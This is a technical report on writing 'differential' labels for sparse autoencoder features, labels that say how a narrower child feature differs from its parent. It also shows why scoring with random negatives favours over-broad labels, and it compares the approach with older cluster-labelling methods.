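# Labels that say how a narrower sparse autoencoder feature differs from its parent

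## Parent and child features, and what a differential label says

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many units, each active on only a small share of text. Researchers train these networks to find out what a language model represents. The units have no names, so a second language model usually reads some texts on which a unit is active and writes a short description, or label, for it. A larger autoencoder often has several narrow units where a smaller one had a single broad unit, and when the second model labels each of these related units on its own, they tend to get almost the same label. A differential label describes what a narrow unit shares with the broad one, and then what makes it narrower.

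### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mix of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions.

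It has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations $x$ at one token and computes one number for each of its units. Researchers call such a unit a latent or a feature, and the two words mean the same thing here. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, latent $i$ has the value

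$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The latent is active on a token when this value is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from a constant plus one direction $d_i$ for each latent, in proportion to how active the latent is:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$, that grows with total activity. The penalty favours reconstructing $x$ with few active latents. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, on average.

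Decoder directions also show which latents are related. Templeton and colleagues found that latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio had directions close to that of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away.

Training does not attach a meaning to a latent. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder, and people and models named it by looking at its activating examples. An activating example is a short text on which a latent is active, usually with the active tokens marked.

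### How one feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues used the name "feature splitting" for the way one latent is replaced by several narrower ones as the autoencoder grows. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same one-layer model. With 512 latents, one latent covered base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three covered base64, and with 16,384, many more did. Together, the three seemed to respond to the same text as the original one. One responded mainly to letters within base64 strings and another to digits. The third had no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and saw that its strongest examples contained encoded ASCII text, a real difference from its siblings that readers would not see in the undecoded examples.

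Templeton and colleagues found a San Francisco latent in a Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder with 1 million latents. It split into two latents in the autoencoder with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The original latent is the parent, and the eleven are its children and one another's siblings.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts the idea in terms of sets. If $P$ is the set of inputs that activate the parent and $C_1, \dots, C_r$ are the sets that activate its children, then splitting means

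$$P \approx C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_r, \qquad C_j \cap C_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

so the children together cover the parent's range and barely overlap.

Bricken and colleagues warn that the structure of real families is more complex than a tree, since latents can merge as well as split from one autoencoder size to the next, leaving some children with more than one plausible parent. A general latent can also stay inactive where a more specific one has taken over its role, a failure that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) and other work call absorption.

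Some narrow latents have no parent. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar existing latent, while others added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in their two larger autoencoders, but nothing corresponding to them in the smallest.

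The parent and child can also come from the same autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a design that simultaneously trains nested autoencoders of increasing size within one dictionary. The early latents have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, so they tend to learn general concepts, while the later latents tend to learn more specific ones.

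### How a latent gets its label

A person could label a few hundred latents by hand, but not 34 million. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline that labels latents in three steps.

To collect activations, Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the language model and its autoencoder and recorded where each latent was active.

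The explainer, the language model that writes the label, gets 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and the strength of each activation is listed underneath. The explainer's task is to briefly describe what the examples have in common. Labeling a million latents cost about $200 at the prices of the time.

The choice of examples strongly affects a label's wording. For one latent, the strongest examples alone produced a label about buffers that separate or protect one thing from another. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths added the colloquial "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label predicted the latent's activity much better. For another latent, the strongest examples gave a clear label about food, while the wider sample gave a muddled one about prepositions and articles. *Understanding and Steering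 Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 write-up from the interpretability company Goodfire, also takes examples from across the range. In both pipelines, the explainer works from texts on which the latent is active. A stand-alone label is one the explainer writes this way, without seeing related latents.

In the last step, a scorer, also a language model, uses the label to predict where the latent is active. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier, and two of their tests are most relevant here.

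In detection scoring, the scorer reads whole, unmarked texts and decides which of them activate the latent. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version in which the scorer gets 14 shuffled texts for each latent, ten random and four from the latent's activating examples. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored about 0.74, compared with 0.51 for a label unrelated to the latent.

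In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent is active on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues show the scorer a practice case with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". A sentence with "tight end" marked counts as correct, but a sentence about line coaches with "about" and "men" marked does not. The practice case for detection uses the same label, and in its answer key a sentence about tackles and guards counts as a match while one about a defensive end does not, a distinction the label doesn't explain.

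A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. One label in the study, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but it could not tell which sentences would activate the latent, because so many sentences contain linking verbs.

The best test for a child latent depends on how it differs from its siblings. The base64 latents for letters and digits will often be active in the same string, which makes them hard to distinguish with whole-text detection, so fuzzing is the better test. Detection is the natural choice when siblings differ in what the text is about.

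### The shared part and the distinguishing clause

A differential label has a shared part, which names what the child feature has in common with its parent, and a distinguishing clause, which states what makes the child narrower.

Philosophers have long used this form. Aristotle defined a species by its genus, the wider kind it falls under, and its differentia, which distinguishes it within that kind. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic*, is the human being as an animal with the capacity to reason. Biologists who maintain large controlled vocabularies still write definitions this way. Gene Ontology's *Guidelines for GO textual definitions* recommend the pattern "An A that B", where A is the parent term and B separates the new term from its parent and siblings. For example, a spindle microtubule is a microtubule that is part of a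 mitotic or meiotic spindle and has one end anchored at a spindle pole. The OBO Foundry's *Principle: Textual Definitions*, one of its shared rules for such vocabularies, adds that no two terms may have the same definition. Stand-alone labels for sibling latents often break that rule. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, note that features can each be interpretable with no clear distinction between them.

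A differential label differs from a definition in two ways. The editors of a vocabulary decide what a term covers, so its definition settles which cases belong. The texts that activate a latent are already fixed before anyone labels it, so the label is a guess about them and can be wrong. A label also has to meet a lower standard. Aristotle held that "capable of laughing" applies to all humans and only to them, but does not define a human because it leaves out what a human is. A clause of that kind would be good enough for a differential label, which has to pick out the right texts whether or not it explains why the latent is active on them.

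From here on, this report uses an example with invented latents, texts and numbers. The parent is a latent for legal proceedings, active in 5 of every 10,000 contexts (short stretches of text like the ones in the labelling pipeline). The child is a latent for appeals to a higher court, active in 1 of every 10,000. It has two siblings, one for jury selection and one for plea bargains. These rates are realistic, since Paulo and colleagues report that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data, which is 10 in 10,000.

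Suppose the explainer sees only the child's activating examples. They are full of judges, courts, rulings and lawyers, and it writes:

> Court cases and judicial decisions.

This is true of every example it read. It is also true of most texts that activate the parent. The explainer might have hit on appeals by luck, or because the word "appeal" kept turning up, but with no other legal texts to compare, it has no way to know which of the many things its examples share is the one that matters. A differential label for the same latent would be:

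> Legal proceedings in which a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision.

In the differential label, "legal proceedings" is the part shared with the parent, and the rest distinguishes the child. In an invented example, three sentences all activate the parent. In the first, an appeals panel considers a request to overturn a conviction. In the second, lawyers question forty potential jurors, and in the third, a defendant agrees to plead guilty to a lesser charge. A scorer given the stand-alone label could reasonably accept all three, but given the differential label it should accept only the first, which is the only one that activates the child.

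The clause should therefore hold for texts that activate both the parent and the child, and fail for parent-only examples, which activate the parent but not the child. A clause such as "involving a judge" might hold for all of the child's examples and still not meet this standard, because it also holds for many parent-only examples.

If the child is active only where the parent is, a fifth of the parent's contexts activate the child and the rest are parent-only. Some of the parent-only contexts activate the jury or plea-bargain latent, and others may activate neither. A sample of 10 million tokens, the size that Paulo and colleagues used, contains about 312,500 contexts of 32 tokens. The parent would be active in about 156 of them and the child in about 31. Their explainer is normally given 40 examples, so the child would have too few for the explainer and none left for scoring.

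## Why labels written one feature at a time miss the difference

An explainer that sees only the appeals latent's own examples may well label it "Court cases and judicial decisions". That label is too broad, but the usual test would give it a high score because of how the negatives are chosen. Negatives are texts that don't activate the latent, so the scorer should reject them. Most pipelines draw them at random from ordinary text, very little of which is about court cases.

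### Random negatives almost never include the parent's texts

Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 activating texts, spread evenly over the latent's range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating texts. Suppose a researcher reuses the parent's label, "Legal proceedings", for its child, the appeals latent. Assume that the child is active only where the parent is, and that an ideal scorer accepts a text as "Legal proceedings" exactly when the parent is active on it.

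The parent is active in 5 of 10,000 contexts and the child in 1 of those 5, which leaves 4 parent-only contexts. The chance that a random negative is parent-only is therefore 4 in 9,999, or about 0.0004. A set of 100 random negatives contains 0.04 parent-only texts on average, and about 96% of such sets contain none.

The scorer accepts every positive, because every appeal is a legal proceeding. It rejects every negative except the rare parent-only one. The balanced accuracy is

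$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{9{,}995}{9{,}999}\right) \approx 0.9998$$

and a perfect label would score 1. Now swap the random negatives for 100 parent-only texts. The scorer accepts all 200 texts, so it gets every positive right and every negative wrong, and the within-parent score is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Someone who used the label to search ordinary text would find that about four in five matches were wrong. In the sample of 312,500 contexts, the scorer would accept about 156, and only 31 of them would activate the child. Balanced accuracy with random negatives barely reflects these errors because the 125 mistakes are a tiny share of more than 312,000 non-activating contexts. The sample has enough parent-only texts for a proper test, but a researcher would need to draw about 2,500 random negatives to expect one of them.

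Random negatives also favour labels that are too broad over labels that are too narrow. Suppose that "Appeals against criminal convictions" is true of 60% of the child's texts and of nothing else. With the same ideal scorer, three candidate labels for the appeals latent would score as follows:

| Label | Random negatives | Parent-only negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Legal proceedings | 0.9998 | 0.5 |
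| Appeals against criminal convictions | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Legal proceedings in which a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision | 1 | 1 |

With random negatives, the parent's label scores much higher than the narrow one, even though the narrow label never leads the scorer to accept a wrong text. Anyone who generates several labels and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to keep a broad one.

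EleutherAI, the group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, described this bias in July 2024. Its example is a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "stop" covers all the activating texts and many others, while a label that mentions only "don't" misses some activating texts. Paulo and colleagues add that random negatives can't show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because they are unlikely to contain the word.

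Random negatives are no more useful when the scorer makes mistakes, as real scorers do. Suppose the scorer accepts 80% of the texts that fit a label and 5% of those that don't. With random negatives, a perfect label for the child would score 0.875, and the parent's label would score only 0.00015 less. With 100 texts of each kind, sampling noise moves the score by about 0.02, more than a hundred times that gap. With parent-only negatives, the child's label would still score 0.875, but the parent's would score 0.5.

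The assumption that the child is active only where the parent is matters a little more. If the parent were inactive on a fifth of the child's texts, the ideal scorer would reject those texts, and the parent's label would score 0.9 with random negatives. In practice the drop in score would probably be smaller, since "Legal proceedings" is a fair description of an appeal whether or not the parent latent is active on it.

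Researchers still use random negatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies how choices in a scoring pipeline affect the scores, draws ten for each latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the SAEBench procedure, which also uses ten. At the invented rates, ten random negatives contain 0.004 parent-only texts on average. Fuzzing scores can look high for a different reason. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the middle token was marked scored 0.979 on a set of stored tests, while the language models scored 0.838.

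### How often latents share a label

If a test rewards broad labels, many latents can end up with the same one. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted shared labels among 722 latents from two language models. Human experts had labelled all the latents using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents.

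The experts sometimes knew more than they put in the label. Their separate notes on the "plural nouns" latents mention algebra, scientific writing and, in one case, several languages. A distinguishing clause would contain details like these. In all, 70 latents had notes, and 39 of the notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

McCann's count is weak evidence about parents and children, though. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 60 appeared in more than one layer of a model. Latents in different layers come from different autoencoders, so many of the latents that share a label can't be siblings. McCann expects language models to reuse labels even more than the experts did, but did not test this.

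McCann also proves that two latents with the same label and identical activity on the test texts must get the same detection score. This result has little bearing on siblings, which are active on different texts. The arithmetic with random negatives is more relevant, because it shows that a shared label can score well for both siblings even when no text activates both.

### Tests with negatives from similar latents

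EleutherAI tried a harder version of the detection task in the same July 2024 write-up. For each latent, the scorer now had to reject the strongest examples of its ten nearest neighbours, the latents whose decoder directions were closest to its own by cosine similarity. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance.

EleutherAI concluded that the labels were not specific enough to separate very similar contexts. But it put the result in an appendix because similar latents often fire on the same texts, and it had not removed those texts from the negatives. A scorer that correctly says such a text activates the latent is therefore marked wrong.

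If this overlap meant that half of the negatives really activated the latent, even a perfect label with an ideal scorer would get only 0.75. But overlap alone could bring the score down to 0.5 only if every negative activated the latent. This also holds for an imperfect scorer that accepts the mislabelled negatives as often as the positives. So unless the neighbours were near duplicates, the labels probably caused part of the drop. EleutherAI also found that accuracy rose again with more distant neighbours, which fits both explanations, since distant latents probably share fewer texts and less meaning.

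Two months later Goodfire published a test that seemed to show the opposite. Anthropic's Claude had written labels for the latents of an autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. For each label, Goodfire found the ten nearest labels in an embedding space, where labels with similar meanings lie close together. It then gave a language model the latent's label and four examples, one from the latent and three distractors, and asked it to pick the one from the latent. Goodfire ran this test ten times for each latent. It published the result as a chart, without giving numbers in the text, and wrote in the caption that its pipeline can distinguish "even similar features".

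The two results can both be right, because the tests differ in several ways. EleutherAI's scorer had to accept or reject each text, while Goodfire's model only had to find the best match among four. For example, the stand-alone label "Court cases and judicial decisions" might be tested on an appeal ruling, a jury selection, a plea bargain and a police interview. The label reasonably describes at least the first three, so a scorer judging each text separately might accept them all. A model that has to choose one would probably pick the appeal ruling, the most obvious judicial decision, so the same vague label could fail EleutherAI's test and pass Goodfire's.

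The two groups also chose neighbours differently. Goodfire chose latents with similar labels, which makes its test demanding in one respect, since these are the latents the explainer described most alike. But if the explainer described two closely related latents in different words, Goodfire's test might never compare them. EleutherAI chose neighbours by the latents' directions, not their labels. Neither group looked for a parent, so neither set out to test labels on parent-only examples. The groups also used different explainers and studied different language models.

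Paulo and colleagues later cited both write-ups as evidence that a significant fraction of labels can't distinguish between very similar latents. EleutherAI's result supports this, subject to its caveat about overlap. Goodfire drew the opposite conclusion from its own test. Many labels could still fail that test even with an average result well above chance, but Goodfire gave no figures, so its result is weak evidence for either conclusion.

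A more recent experiment avoids the overlap problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), which is mainly about other ways of evaluating autoencoders, tested labels for 100 randomly chosen latents in each of eight language models. The explainer saw up to 30 activating examples and wrote a one-sentence label. The hard negatives were texts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction was active and the target latent was not. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, took turns as explainer and scorer.

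Delisle and Tan report AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a random activating text above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over the eight models fell from 0.79 with random negatives to 0.68 with hard ones when Qwen was the explainer, and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral was. The labels therefore lost between 30% and 40% of their advantage over guessing.

Of the three tests, this one gives the best evidence that stand-alone labels leave out much of what separates similar latents, because none of its negatives activates the target. It also suggests that the labels are more informative than EleutherAI's result implied. Part of the difference may come from the measure, because AUROC, like Goodfire's test, compares texts with one another. A vague label therefore gets credit whenever the right texts fit it slightly better than the wrong ones, which it would not get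 from a scorer that has to accept or reject each text.

The autoencoders in this experiment were also small, with only four times as many latents as there are numbers in the activations. A larger autoencoder would probably have more finely split latents that are harder to label well. But both explainers are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one might guess the important detail more often, even without seeing any related latents.

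Researchers can now run harder tests without much extra work. The page *Automated Interpretability* describes an option in EleutherAI's software library that searches for texts that are similar in meaning to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. McCann notes that Ma and colleagues use similar counterexamples. Such texts are more likely than random ones to activate only the parent, but the search doesn't check whether they do.

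### Five coffee latents in one layer

In an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues looked closely at the five latents whose labels mention coffee. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels. For each latent, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that should suit its label better than the other four labels. The terms for the café latent included "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist", and those for the drinks latent included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew".

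They then measured how strongly each latent responded to each group of terms. They rescaled the activations so that latents with different maximum strengths could be compared, then added them up over the ten terms. The rows of the table below are latents and the columns are groups of terms, in the same order. The bold numbers show each latent's response to the terms chosen for its own label.

| Label of the latent (shortened) | Drinks terms | General terms | Experience terms | Café terms | Culture terms |
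|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | **0.48** | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee in general | 1.89 | **2.02** | 1.45 | 2.5 | 4.16 |
| Coffee experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | **0.86** | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | **4.18** | 3.35 |
| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | **1.09** |

If the labels described what set the latents apart, the bold numbers would be the largest in their rows and columns. Only the café latent's bold number is the largest in its row. The experience latent responded less to its own terms than to any of the other four groups. The bold number is the largest in two of the five columns, those for general terms and café terms. Assigning the five labels at random would, on average, make the bold number the largest in one row and one column, so these labels did barely better than chance.

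However, the test is small, with only ten terms per label, which the researchers chose by hand. It is also unclear how they rescaled the numbers. According to the caption, the numbers are normalised for each column, yet the column totals range from 5.57 to 11.61. This matters most when comparing numbers within a row, because they come from different columns. Ronge and colleagues also did not identify a parent, so the five latents might be children of a broad coffee latent in a smaller autoencoder, or they might just be similar.

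Ronge and colleagues considered two explanations. The latents may overlap so much that there is little difference to describe, or they may differ in ways the labels leave out. The table isn't enough to tell which is right for the group as a whole, but another of their experiments suggests a real difference for the drinks latent.

That experiment compared words on their own with the same words in short phrases. The drinks latent did not respond to "coffee" by itself. It was active mainly on words that came after "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "drank poison". The general coffee latent was active on "coffee" whatever the surrounding words. The drinks latent's dependence on context probably explains why it responded so weakly in the table, since most of the test terms were not in phrases about drinking. A label such as "the thing someone drinks, after words like 'drank'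 or 'cup of'" would have described the latent better than "particularly wine and coffee" and set it apart from the general coffee latent.

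## Existing methods for naming a group by what sets it apart

Researchers working on search systems faced a similar problem before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Their programs group documents with similar wording into clusters, and each cluster needs a name. Some programs also place small clusters inside larger ones, and if both get the same name, people browsing the collection can't tell which one they want. The early methods pick single words instead of writing descriptions, but their results depend just as much on which texts the program compares.

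### Words that are common in one cluster and rare in others

Stanford NLP's *Cluster labeling*, a section of a textbook by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, describes two ways to label a cluster. Cluster-internal labelling uses only the cluster's own documents, for example by listing the highest-weighted words in the cluster or taking the title of its most central document. Differential labelling compares how often words occur in the cluster and in other clusters. A stand-alone label for a latent is equivalent to a cluster-internal label.

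The textbook compares differential and cluster-internal labels on 10,000 Reuters news stories. The cluster-internal word lists contained more useless entries, such as "000", "cents" and "september". Titles were easier to read but less reliable. One cluster was mainly about oil, but its most central story had a misleading title about a hurricane and was in the cluster only because the storm had affected oil prices. For another cluster, however, the title indicated the conflict in Chechnya, which the differential list missed.

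In a hierarchy, a cluster's name has to distinguish it from its siblings, its parent and its own children. The parent contains all of the cluster's documents, so a simple comparison of the two sets partly compares documents with themselves. For a child latent, comparing its examples with examples that activate the parent but not the child solves this problem.

The legal example shows how much the comparison matters. Suppose 200 texts activate the legal-proceedings latent. Of these, 40 also activate the appeals latent and 160 are parent-only. The chi-square test, one of the textbook's differential methods, measures how far a word's counts are from what they would be if the word were equally common in both groups:

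$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

Here $O$ is an observed count and $E$ is the count expected if the word were equally common in both groups. The sum covers four counts, the texts with and without the word in each group. Suppose "appellate" occurs in 20 of the child's 40 texts and 4 of the 160 parent-only texts. That is 24 of 200 texts overall, so the expected count for the child is 4.8. The four terms are 48.13, 6.56, 12.03 and 1.64, which add up to about 68.4. The table gives the scores of three other words.

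| Word | Child's texts (of 40) | Parent-only texts (of 160) | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| court | 30 | 112 | 0.4 |
| appellate | 20 | 4 | 68.4 |
| jurors | 0 | 48 | 15.8 |
| certiorari | 3 | 0 | 12.2 |

"Court" is the most common of the four words in the child's texts, but it scores almost nothing because it is nearly as common in the parent-only texts. If 160 random texts replace the parent-only ones, and one of them mentions a tennis court while none contains "appellate", "court" scores 135.1 and "appellate" 88.9. The word that fits the whole parent then ranks first.

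The last two rows show why a high score isn't enough. "Jurors" scores well because it is missing from the child's texts, so it could only help describe what the child is not. "Certiorari", a higher court's order to send up a case for review, occurs only in the child's texts, but in just 3 of the 40. The textbook recommends combining a differential test with a penalty for rare words, since a rare word may not represent the whole cluster.

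### Methods that use the hierarchy

In *Automatically labeling hierarchical clusters*, Treeratpituk and Callan (2006) judge each candidate label using the cluster, its parent and statistics for the whole collection. In their experiments, the labels resembled those that human editors had given to categories in the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites. This is evidence that the labels read like sensible names, but it doesn't show that they pick out the right documents.

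*Inferring Hierarchical Descriptions* (Glover, Pennock and colleagues, 2002) tried to label a cluster without using its parent. For each word, the method uses the share of the cluster's documents that contain it and the share of the whole collection that does. In the paper's simplified example, 20% of all documents mention science, 5% mention biology and 1% mention botany. Within the biology cluster, every document mentions both science and biology, and a fifth mention botany. "Science" is common in the cluster and fairly common in the collection, which suggests a parent term. "Biology" is common in the cluster but rarer in the collection, so it suits the cluster. "Botany" covers only part of the cluster and is probably a child term.

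Glover and colleagues tested this on 41 Open Directory categories. The five highest-ranked parent terms included the correct parent for every category, and in about 80% of categories the top term for the cluster itself matched the editors' name or meant essentially the same thing. They had set the cutoffs by hand after looking at data from these categories, so the method would probably do worse on new ones.

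The method would also work poorly on the appeals latent. Both "court" and "appellate" are common in its texts and rare in ordinary text, so with the published cutoffs both would count as names for the cluster itself. Glover and colleagues recognise that narrower topics need lower cutoffs but don't say how to find them. Comparing the latent's texts directly with parent-only texts avoids the problem.

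Siblings can help too. Moura, dos Santos and Rezende (2018), in *An experimental comparison of label selection methods for hierarchical document clusters*, describe a weight that Muhr and colleagues proposed in 2010 to favour words found in only one sibling:

$$e^{s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n}{m}+1\right)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the share of the cluster's documents that contain the word, $n$ is the number of children the parent has, and $m$ is the number of those children in which the word occurs. The legal-proceedings latent has three children. If "court" occurs in all three, its weight for the appeals latent is about 1.47. If "appellate" occurs only in the appeals texts, its weight is about 2.29. But a single plea-bargain text containing "appellate" would raise $m$ to 2 and cut the weight to 1.51, close to that of "court". Chi-square is less sensitive to a single text because it uses the number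 of texts in each group.

Moura and colleagues compared sixteen labelling methods on five document collections. In one test, similar to detection scoring, they turned the labels into search queries and measured how well the queries retrieved the right documents. In another, they measured coherence, which is how often the words in a label occur together in a reference collection. Two methods that avoid repeating words between general and specific labels mostly had low coherence, but they also produced some of the most coherent individual labels. Moura and colleagues suggest that the shorter, non-repeating word lists may be the cause. A differential label doesn't have to make this trade-off, because its shared part keeps the parent's meaning.

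A more basic limit of word lists is that documents often don't contain the word for their subject. Glover and colleagues found "multimedia" in only 13% of the pages in the Multimedia category. When they replaced each page with the text around links pointing to it, the figure rose to 42%, because people who link to a page tend to describe it. Likewise, a text about an appeal might say that three judges threw out a conviction but never use "appeal" or "appellate". A language model can recognise what such texts have in common.

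### Descriptions of the difference between two sets of texts

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to complete a sentence about how two groups of texts differ. The model saw samples from both groups and proposed several descriptions. A second model, the verifier, checked how often each description held on a larger sample, and the system ranked the descriptions by the result.

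For the appeals latent, the two groups would be the child's examples and parent-only examples. Suppose the model proposes "mentions a judge" and "asks a higher court to review a decision". When the verifier checks more texts, the first description might be true of 90% of the child's texts and 85% of the parent-only ones, and the second of 95% and 5%. The first could easily look convincing in a small sample, but in the larger one it separates the groups by only 5 percentage points, compared with 90 for the second.

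Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 pairs of text groups for which people had already described the difference. A smaller GPT-3 model without further training produced a description similar to the human one 7% of the time. With training and ranking it reached 61%, and a larger model reached 76%. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages matter less than the size of the improvement. People had also been able to state the difference between the groups in each pair, which they may not be able to do for a latent and its parent.

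Anthropic uses a similar contrast in Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models without staff reading individual conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude first summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries. Claude then names each group after seeing some of its summaries and some similar ones from other groups. These similar outside summaries are much more useful than random ones. For a group about fixing Python code, they would cover other programming questions, so "programming help" would clearly be a poor name because it describes those too.

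To test Clio, Anthropic generated thousands of artificial conversations with known topics, and the system recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. The test measured the summaries, grouping and names together, so it doesn't show how much the outside texts improved the names. Clio also chooses the outside texts by similarity of meaning. If texts for a latent were chosen the same way, some might activate neither the child nor its parent.

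### How published feature hierarchies got their names

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on numerical representations of about 425,000 astronomy and machine learning abstracts. For each feature, they showed their explainer, GPT-4o, the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and some that did not activate it, chosen at random rather than from related features. They told GPT-4o to list what the activating abstracts had in common, rule out anything also present in the others, and choose a concept at the right level of detail in at most eight words.

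This prompt could produce a differential label if the negatives were abstracts that activate the parent feature. Random abstracts mostly rule out what is common across the whole field, because they rarely activate the parent. In the smallest autoencoder, 16 of 3,072 features are active on each abstract, so the average feature is active on about 0.5% of abstracts. Even if a parent were active on 5%, three random abstracts would include at least one that activates it only about 14% of the time.

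O'Neill and colleagues also used three negatives in their test. They showed the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, three activating and three non-activating abstracts, one at a time, and it output its confidence that the feature was active on each. The median correlation between its confidence and the feature's real activity was between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning, depending on the autoencoder, and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy. By the same arithmetic as before, a label that fitted the parent could score well on this test.

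Some of the labels are specific anyway. Three astronomy autoencoders of different sizes all have a general feature for periodicity, but only the largest has a feature labelled "Quasiperiodic oscillations in blazars" (blazars are a type of very bright galactic core). This reads like a differential label because it names a kind of periodicity and the objects that show it. An explainer can write such a label without seeing the parent if the child's strongest examples are all about the same unusual thing.

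O'Neill and colleagues also came close to testing a child feature with its parent's label. They took eight machine-learning features from an astronomy autoencoder and gave each the label of the most similar feature in the autoencoder trained on machine-learning papers. On average, the correlation fell by only 0.07 and the F1 score, a measure of yes-or-no accuracy, by 0.06. They took this as a sign that the matched features represent the same concepts.

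Another possible explanation is that the negatives were chosen at random. Few astronomy abstracts are about neural networks, so almost any label that mentions them would be enough to rule out most of the negatives. Swapping the label of the feature "Artificial Neural Networks" for that of its match did not lower the correlation, even though the similarity between the two features' activity was only 0.02. Two other swaps did cause large drops. Replacing "Automation and Machine Learning" with "Automation in computational processes" lowered the correlation by 0.47, and replacing "Deep learning" with "CNNs and Applications" also lowered it substantially. So even with random negatives, the test can detect a label that is clearly wrong for a feature.

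O'Neill and colleagues grouped related features into families, each with a broad parent and narrower children that tend to be active on the same abstracts as the parent. GPT-4o named each family from its members' labels. The names were fairly accurate, with median F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.86. They describe what the members share, so a name of this kind could supply the shared part of a differential label, but not the clause that distinguishes a child from its parent.

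In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), Muchane, Richardson and colleagues built the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Each broad latent has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 child latents, which can contribute only when the parent is active. They trained it on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text.

Their figures show names next to the texts that most strongly activate each latent. An airport latent has children for US airports, airport size and the word "airport" itself, and a latent for question words has children for "What", "Where" and "Who". These names are short, and they are clear when read with the parent's name. But a latent named "marriage" has children named "divorce", "engagement" and "marriage". The examples for the child named "marriage" include a honeymoon, married life and *The Marriage of Figaro*. Its name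 makes sense beside its siblings, as marriage itself rather than the events before or after it, but it is identical to the parent's name and so doesn't distinguish the two on its own.

Muchane and colleagues did not use these names in their measurements. They tested how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, how often narrow latents absorb a general latent's role, and whether the same latents are active on a text and its translation. They avoided general automated labelling scores because earlier work had found such scores misleading, especially for abstract features.

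Their design would suit a test of differential labels because it fixes which latent is the parent. But the autoencoder keeps a single child for each active parent, often at a very low strength, so there may be few tokens on which the parent is active without a child. A researcher would therefore have to take most negatives from tokens on which a sibling was chosen, or count a child as active only above some threshold.

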